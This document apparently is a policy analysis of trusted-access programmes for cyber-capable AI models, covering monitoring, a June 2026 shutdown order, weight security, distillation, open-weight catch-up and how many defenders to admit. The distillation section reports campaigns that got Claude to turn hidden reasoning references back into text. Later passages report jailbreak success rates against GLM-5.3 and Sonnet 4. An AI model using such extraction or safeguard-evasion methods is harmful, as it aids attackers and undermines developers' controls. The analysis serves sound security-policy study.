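When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, it began requiring 30 days of data retention on every platform. Securosis quotes Amazon's warning to customers who opted in that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary". Under Anthropic's current rules, the stored data stays with the cloud provider when customers use the models through Amazon or Google. Anthropic's staff can't read it by default, but a small group of reviewers may do so when, for example, an automated system flags something. Every access goes into a log that the reviewers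 can't alter.

Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that banks, healthcare providers and law firms objected to the requirement, and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the new models. Anthropic replied that some attackers had used credentials stolen from business customers, and that it could hardly detect this without monitoring. But after talking to more than 100 customers, it agreed to keep the monitoring data in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI had announced a system for monitoring without retention a month earlier.

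The change affects restricted models less than Willing's headline suggests. Anthropic's *Covered Models* temporarily allows zero retention only for the Fable models and keeps the 30-day rule for Mythos. Classifiers still check requests as they arrive, whether or not the requests are stored.

If Anthropic extends customer-controlled storage to Mythos, the programme will lose some protection against insiders. Customers will decide who reviews flagged activity, and at some members the reviewer could be the person misusing the account, as happened at Trenchant. A developer could reduce this risk by keeping its own record of the account, time and volume of each request, but none of its content. That record would have been enough to show that a contractor was using Mythos in April.

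### Giving out findings instead of the model

A developer can also limit what each user can get out of the model. Claude Security, for example, returns flaws and suggested fixes from a Mythos scan without letting customers talk to the model. Anthropic requires a person to approve each fix, and anyone who wants help applying one uses the other Claude models their organisation already has.

Such limits affect how many parties a programme can admit, because expected harm depends on what a leak yields as well as on how likely it is. Suppose that someone who breaks into a Claude Security account gains 2% as much as someone who breaks into a full Mythos account, and that both kinds of account are equally likely to leak. Then 2,000 Claude Security customers add as much expected harm as 40 full members. Adding them to a programme with 200 full members would give it 11 times as many participants but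 only 20% more expected harm.

The 2% is a guess and could be too low. Anthropic intends the product for code that the customer owns, but anyone can download the source code of the Linux kernel and many other widely used programs. If a dishonest customer could submit that code, the scan would list flaws that affect millions of machines. A suggested fix also shows a skilled attacker where the flaw is, as Microsoft's monthly updates do. The attacker would still have to write the exploit, perhaps with a less capable model.

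A thief who steals an honest customer's results usually learns about flaws in only one company's code, and the results become worthless once that company fixes them. A developer should still count the security companies that build Mythos into their products as full holders.

### The June order to switch off two models

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a US government directive tested how fast a developer can withdraw a model. It ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals from both models and arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

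Anthropic could not filter users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. It needed Amazon's help to shut down the copies in Amazon's cloud, and InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic asked Amazon the same day to revoke all access through Bedrock.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that conversations between Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and government officials prompted the order. Anthropic later found that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. Taking Fable 5 away therefore did little to keep that ability from attackers.

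| User and model | After 12 June | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| General users of Fable 5 | Lost access | Regained it on 1 July |
| Selected US defenders and infrastructure companies with Mythos 5 | Lost access | The government approved their return on 26 June |
| Other Glasswing members with Mythos 5 | Lost access | Still waiting on 30 June |
| Some early members with Mythos Preview | Kept access | No interruption |
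| Users of Anthropic's other models | Kept access | No interruption |

The directive named Mythos 5 but not the older Preview, so some early members could keep using Preview. Two of them, the network company Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, confirmed that they still had it. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost access. The reason is less clear, but the agency may have had only the newer model. *Anthropic Restores Mythos 5 Access for Select US Organizations After Government Approval* (GovCon Wire) reports that parts of the NSA also lost Mythos 5. A judgement about who could be trusted would not easily explain why some private firms kept a restricted model while parts of an American intelligence agency lost a newer one.

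On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that suitable safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Lutnick later confirmed the government had relaxed the controls. By then Anthropic had trained the new classifier and promised the government earlier access to future models. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

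The episode suggests that a developer can end hosted access within about a day, even for a product with very many users. Almost all of the delay in ending a real leak is therefore time spent detecting it.

If a developer suspended all members for 19 days each time it found a leak, members in the earlier example would lose an average of 6 days of use over nine months, more than the 4 days lost to the leaks themselves. The developer could close a single account instead, but to do so with confidence, it has to know whose account it is and what else that person can reach.

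The order didn't require anyone to return anything. Members who lost access to Mythos 5 still had the flaws and exploits it had already found for them.

### How well developers guard the weights

The usual scale for protection against theft of the weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND. The report defines five security levels according to which attackers a developer's defences should withstand.

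| Level | Attackers that the defences should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised cybercriminals and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

The report identifies 38 distinct ways to steal weights and estimates which kinds of attacker could use each, according to Irregular's summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the report.

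Developers rarely say which level they meet. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists measures instead, including isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access, and stronger protection and encryption for weights. In August, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet these requirements. When it released the model in September, OpenAI added that it encrypts checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training.

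Anthropic once promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. Version 3 of its safety policy drops that promise and treats SL4 as a recommendation for the whole industry, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The company argued that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, and it did not weaken its existing protections. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed a recommendation that developers guard against insiders, including the chief executive. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic aims to complete most of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027.

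In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a specialist said that most leading developers were finishing SL2 or settling into SL3, and that a few might have started on parts of SL4, but stressed that this was a personal estimate. If it is roughly right, a determined foreign intelligence service could probably steal the weights of some leading models. Developers can't fix this quickly, because some measures for the highest level involve buildings and hardware that take years to plan.

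Even a small chance of the weights being stolen matters for the defenders' head start. If the head start is meant to last nine months, a 4% yearly chance of theft shortens it on average by about as much as the reversible leaks from all 200 holders in the earlier example. A 10% chance shortens it by about 10 days on average. The developer would face this risk even if it admitted nobody, so one that already finds account leaks quickly may gain more from protecting the weights than from turning members away.

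The formula assumes that any theft ends the head start for everyone, which is probably too pessimistic. A state that stole a model would need many advanced chips to run it at scale, and would have good reason not to share it. Most hospitals and small companies could then keep their head start over the criminals who normally attack them, although the state's own targets would lose theirs.

Knowledge of how to build such models is harder to secure because it is spread among many people. RAND has extended its framework to cover this knowledge and judges that most leading developers may already follow the practices required at the lower levels.

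### Copying abilities through a model's answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. But a competitor can do it without permission, and closing its accounts doesn't affect the model it has already trained.

Distillation usually requires very many answers. OpenAI has drawn attention to the practice since early 2025. Anthropic's February disclosure covered three Chinese developers, and in September Anthropic described new campaigns by seven. The counts below are Anthropic's own, and the periods differ too much for a fair ranking.

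| Developer | Exchanges disclosed in February 2026 | Exchanges disclosed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu | None | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given |
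| SenseTime | None | No count given; it bought transcripts from data vendors |

Many of these campaigns sought Claude's reasoning, the working it produces before answering, because such reasoning is especially useful for training. Anthropic hides the full reasoning and returns a coded reference to it. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the original text. Anthropic has since made the reasoning harder to extract this way.

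Early detection can help even here. In February, Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. But when Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected almost half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. It could have missed some, but the volume of traffic that distillation needs is a better reason for confidence. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign collected nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account. At that pace, a single stolen Mythos login would take almost 11 years to supply the 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Zhipu. But an API key with no volume limit could be much faster. Anthropic also found in its own research that fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected can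 produce large gains.

Zhipu's campaign came closest to the abilities that trusted access programmes are meant to restrict. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, the company built hacking exercises from public records of software flaws and tried to collect Fable's solutions. It gave up on Fable because the model's safeguards spoiled the results, and instead took solutions mainly from another American developer's top model. It used Claude Opus 4.6, an older model with weaker safeguards, mostly to grade the solutions.

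Safeguards on hacking requests may not be enough, because skill at reasoning carries over from one subject to another. Anthropic found that training a model on a leading model's answers can help it acquire dangerous cyber or biological abilities, even when those answers contain little about either subject. A rival could therefore improve its own model's hacking by training it on ordinary programming answers from Fable, the public version of Mythos, without access to the restricted version. Reducing the vetted group from 200 organisations to 50 would not slow that rival down.

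## How long containment must hold and what exclusion costs

Keeping a model away from attackers helps only until they can get the same ability elsewhere. After that, a leak does little extra harm, and the restriction mainly hurts the defenders it excludes. Axios reports that when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, Anthropic expected another company to need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skills. Within about five months, anyone could download a model that nearly matched it in Anthropic's own tests.

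### OpenAI's early match

The first challenge to the forecast came after 23 days, on 30 April, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) gives the scores on the institute's expert-level security tasks as 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos. GPT-5.5 also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos, a difference too small to mean much.

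Schneier (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that GPT-5.5 was on general release. This didn't give attackers unrestricted use of the model, because OpenAI gave GPT-5.5-Cyber, the version with fewer refusals, only to vetted partners.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 may also have been further apart than their scores indicate. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, explains that some early comparisons used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview, and that both models were close to the maximum score on several tests. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security tests into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval of three to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval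 of one to five months).

If the trend continued, a typical leading model would reach Mythos Preview's level in about November 2026. GPT-5.5 is four months behind by the central estimates, but the intervals are wide enough that the real gap could be anywhere from zero to most of a year.

In a new forecast on 2 June, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to 12 months (between December 2026 and June 2027). It warned that these companies could release the models without safeguards.

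### Open-weight models catch up

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, matter most to the length of the head start because nobody can switch them off. In the summer of 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2, released in June, had the hacking skills of Claude Opus 4.6 from February.

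The open models were cheaper too. One long attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices.

In July an open model still couldn't match Mythos at writing exploits. In a joint assessment, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 component. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the leading models did so for 20 flaws on average. It did complete the 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts, but no defenders were monitoring that network, so the result applies mainly to small, poorly protected organisations.

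Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, came much closer to Mythos Preview. It built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Zhipu withheld the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model, then released them for anyone to use and modify (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived" (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests.

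Getting past a safeguard doesn't always give an attacker anything useful. Riegler and colleagues ran 225 automated attacks against an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, and a second AI model judged 40% of them successful. One of the researchers read the answers and found no usable harmful instructions in them. But GLM-5.3's exploits worked, so this doubt hardly applies to it.

Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has accused it of copying Claude's abilities, so it has reasons to describe GLM-5.3 as dangerous, but the finding also weakens the case for Anthropic's own restrictions. An independent estimate, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is slightly more reassuring. It puts GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's index at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, which would be before Mythos Preview. If open models stay that far behind, they would match Mythos Preview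 in October or early November instead of late August.

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports scores from Moonshot's own test of exploiting real flaws. Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks in July, and Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81% in October. DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%. Moonshot said its model was still behind the best closed ones.

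Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to make the open release safer. A version trained with that material scored 90.5%, so removing it lowered the score by less than ten points, while the rest of the training raised it by nearly 50. If other developers also removed such material, it would probably delay attackers only slightly.

The head start that Mythos Preview gave defenders in April is therefore over, or nearly over. The newer restricted models, Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Cyber, were both released in November, and open models will match them between March and June 2027 if the lag stays at four to seven months. A trusted access programme thus gives defenders a series of short leads, and stolen weights lose most of their advantage over open models within months.

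### How much of the ability is in the tools

An attacker may not need a model as good as Mythos. A model does security work inside a harness, software that gives it code to read, runs what it suggests and checks the results. Riegler and colleagues asked how much of the work a harness can do by itself.

The researchers wrote a program of about 550 lines with nine planted flaws of different kinds and some harmless code that looked suspicious. They then used a tiny open-weight model to look for the flaws. It has 1.2 billion weights, compared with nearly 3 trillion for Kimi K3. The full harness searched the code for known dangerous patterns, gave several copies of the model different roles, fed the program hand-made inputs, and used a standard tool to detect memory errors. For comparison, the researchers removed the pattern search, the hand-made inputs and a step that tidied up the model's labels.

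| Set-up | Planted flaws found |
|---|---|
| Model with the full harness | 9 of 9 |
| Model without the hand-made parts, counting the faulty lines it identified | 2 of 9 |
| Model without the hand-made parts, counting the crashes it caused | 0 of 9 |

The full version took about four minutes on a laptop. Conventional techniques found seven of the nine flaws, and another part of the system also found the only flaw credited to the model's own reading of the code.

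Riegler and colleagues conclude that hacking ability belongs to the whole system, so restricting a model is necessary but not sufficient. Their experiment is narrow evidence for this. They tested five successive versions of the harness on the same nine flaws, improving it along the way, and they concede that the perfect score is little indication of how it would perform on other software. The model was also so weak that the tools had to do almost everything. The result doesn't show that a small model with good tools can replace Mythos, particularly since the test only required finding flaws and causing crashes, which is much easier than writing exploits.

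Better evidence comes from AgentFlow, a system that searches automatically for a good harness. With the same model, the success rate on 89 computer tasks ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the harness. AgentFlow then used an open-weight model to find ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser, two of which let an attacker escape the browser's confinement. The search took 192 graphics processors seven days. At an assumed $2 per processor per hour, it cost about $65,000, roughly a quarter of what a Russian broker agreed to pay Peter Williams for his first stolen exploit.

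One objection is that few attackers can build such a harness. Riegler and colleagues needed months of work and a good knowledge of software flaws, and their model caused no crashes without the harness. They respond that restrictions are aimed mainly at state-backed groups and organised criminals, who have the expertise, and that anyone can copy a harness once someone publishes it. This response is convincing for states but less so for the ordinary criminals who attack hospitals, at least for now. Cisco has already published the specification of its own system for finding flaws so that other defenders can build something similar.

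Defenders need these skills as well. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) suggests, based on early users' experience, that results may depend on how well people direct the models and check their work. A small water company without staff who have these skills would lose little if a developer denied it access, because it couldn't do much with a Mythos account alone.

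### From flaws found to flaws repaired

Defenders have used the head start mostly to find flaws. Anthropic reported on 22 May 2026, six weeks after Project Glasswing began, that most of the 50 or so partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws publicly recorded for 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April and 262% in May.

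Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. The table tracks the flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical.

| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview reported a serious flaw | 6,202 |
| A security firm or Anthropic's staff had checked it | 1,752 |
| The flaw was real | 1,587 |
| The flaw was real and serious | 1,094 |
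| Maintainers had received a report of a serious flaw | 530 |
| Maintainers had repaired it | 75 |

The last two rows include some flaws that maintainers asked to receive before they had been checked. More than 90% of the checked reports described real flaws, so false alarms were a small part of the problem. But only 14% of the serious flaws reported to maintainers had a fix.

Anthropic gave reasons to expect improvement. Most maintainers were still within the 90 days that finders customarily allow for a repair before publishing a flaw, and some had probably made repairs without announcing them. But several told Anthropic they were short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Anthropic expected its existing scans to yield nearly 3,900 serious flaws once people had checked all the results. At 75 repairs a month, those would take more than four years to fix. By October the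 programme had verified over 129,000 flaws of all kinds.

Companies that repair their own code did much better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as Claude Opus 4.6 had found in an earlier version. Customers of Claude Security used Opus 4.7, which is generally available, to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, offer a way to see why. They split the cost of a flaw report that maintainers accept into four parts:

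cost per accepted report = (finding + checking + preparing a fix + maintainers' review) / number of real flaws

Suppose a model produces 1,000 reports at $20 each, and 900 are real. Checking takes four hours per report, and each real flaw takes another six hours to prepare a fix and five for the maintainers to review it. At $100 an hour, the total is $1.41 million, or $1,567 per accepted report. That figure would fall by $22 if finding flaws were free, and by about $770 if the hours were halved.

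The hours are invented, but the pattern matches the maintainers' complaints. Another holder that only finds flaws in other people's code mostly lengthens the queue of flaws waiting to be fixed, while one whose engineers repair its own software, or help volunteers repair theirs, contributes much more to getting flaws fixed.

### Where admission should stop

Each new holder adds some defence and some risk of a leak. A developer that admits the most useful applicants first should stop when the next one would add more risk than defence.

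Suppose that each month in which attackers lack the model's abilities is worth 100 points to defenders as a whole. A new holder needs a month to set up. After that, the first holder adds defence worth 10 points a month, the second adds 5, and the nth adds 10/n. If the head start lasts M months, the nth holder adds in total:

10(M − 1) / n

Suppose also that each holder again has a 0.2% chance of leaking in a year. A permanent leak destroys about half the head start on average, which is worth 50M points. Each holder's expected cost is then:

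(0.002 / 12) × M × 50M = M² / 120

The two are equal when n is 1,200(M − 1)/M². If the developer can end every leak after 14 days, the loss from a leak is only about 46 points, and n becomes roughly 1,300(M − 1)/M.

| Length of the head start | Holders to admit if leaks are permanent | Holders to admit if each leak lasts 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 91 | About 1,190 |
| 9 months | 118 | About 1,160 |
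| 5 months | 192 | About 1,040 |
| 2 months | 300 | About 650 |
| 1 month | 0 | 0 |

When leaks are permanent, a shorter head start justifies admitting more holders, because a leak can cut less time from it. This reverses once the head start is so short that it ends soon after new holders finish setting up. When leaks are reversible, the developer can admit many more holders, and the number falls slowly at first as the head start shrinks. Quick onboarding becomes valuable in both cases, because a developer that could set up a new holder in a week would still have reason to admit some when the head start was only a month.

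The 192 in the five-month row is close to the size of Glasswing only by coincidence. With a 1% leak rate, the five-month figures fall to 38 holders for permanent leaks and about 210 for reversible ones. The figures are even more sensitive to how quickly the benefit of adding holders diminishes. If repairs are such a bottleneck that the nth holder adds 10/n² points a month, the developer should stop at the square root of each original five-month figure, which is 13 holders for permanent leaks and 32 for reversible ones.

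Choosing holders that can fix the vulnerabilities they find may therefore do more to justify a large programme than better login security. A developer could also calculate separate limits for different groups. It might still be worth admitting a software maker with its own engineers as the 500th member, but not a security consultancy that only produces reports, even as the 50th.

Once attackers have an equally good model, restricting access no longer protects anyone and only keeps the model from excluded defenders. Anthropic opened its programme to individual researchers on 6 October, a week after it published its analysis of GLM-5.3. The timing fits this reasoning, but Anthropic may have had other motives, and the programme includes newer models that open ones haven't matched.

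### The dispute over who gets access

Anthropic's case for staged release rests on its statement in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a Mythos-class model. If someone released such a model without them, almost anyone could exploit flawed software cheaply. A staged release would let the most important defenders prepare before a general release, which came in June with Fable 5. Other developers accept at least part of this reasoning, since even Zhipu gave security partners two weeks with GLM-5.3 before releasing the weights.

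Some security leaders, including Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, object that limits on access hurt defenders. An attacker with a stolen account or an open-weight model doesn't need anyone's approval, while a defender may wait months for approval and then still run into refusals. Pesoli and colleagues add that defenders can't safely depend on a few companies to keep tools affordable, accessible and open to inspection, and they recommend combining closed and open models with conventional tools.

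This objection grows stronger as open models improve, but exclusion doesn't harm everyone equally. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 figures, in which attackers got in through software flaws in 20% of breaches and with stolen passwords or similar credentials in 22%. A hospital with weak passwords would gain more from fixing them than from a Mythos account. Exclusion does the most harm when it affects organisations that maintain widely used software, because everyone who uses the software shares the loss. Anthropic says it gives these organisations priority.

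Proposals for "differential access" offer a rule for making such judgements. Developers would promote low-risk tools to everyone, vet the users of riskier ones, and reserve the most dangerous for a few defenders who can protect the model and do a lot of good with it. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Glasswing as a programme of this kind. The approach works less well for important organisations with little money, such as small utilities, which may need the most help and be least able to keep an account secure. It is often better for a trusted firm to run the model for them and hand over the fixes.

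Even a sensible rule leaves open who should apply it. Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" because their admission decisions affect which companies and agencies get the best defences. A bank that is turned away can't appeal to anyone outside the company. Riegler and colleagues argue that if developers decide who may test their models, independent researchers can't easily check whether the claims used to justify the restrictions are true.

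The American government also controls whether other countries get access. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, argue that the June export order showed how quickly allies can lose access, without warning or compensation. Few countries can build a leading model themselves, so they recommend negotiated guarantees of access, shared regional computing and open-weight models as a reserve. A European agency that keeps an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 as a backup won't lose it to an export order, but attackers have the same model, and it is some months behind the leading ones.

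Woodward and Rogoyski also suspect that developers exaggerate the danger. They note that AI companies need enormous investment and have a commercial reason to say their models are frighteningly capable. Sceptics can point to curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data. Its lead maintainer reported that Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools. Replying to criticism that he had been too alarmist, Wiblin put himself at "50/50" on the question in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

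Attackers' behaviour so far also gives sceptics some support. Blanco, citing the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, reports that by 6 October, more than a month after Zhipu released GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the model. If a model close to Mythos Preview made devastating attacks easy, some would probably have appeared by then. But a month is a short time, careful attackers hide their methods, and investigators often can't tell which model wrote an exploit.

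If Mythos was oversold, the restriction protected less than Anthropic thought, but excluded defenders also lost less. Epoch AI's review found that Mythos was a large advance in writing exploits. Its advance in finding flaws was unclear, since Glasswing's results may owe a lot to the free use, worth up to $100 million, that Anthropic offered. Attackers need working exploits, while defenders mostly need to find and fix flaws, which ordinary public models already help them do.

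A working exploit also helps defenders, because it proves that a flaw is real and shows which of many reported flaws to fix first. Anthony Grieco, Cisco's chief security officer, told Insurance Journal (*Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated*, 2026) that Mythos helps experienced staff reduce false alarms. Products such as Claude Security could provide some of this benefit to defenders who don't have the model.
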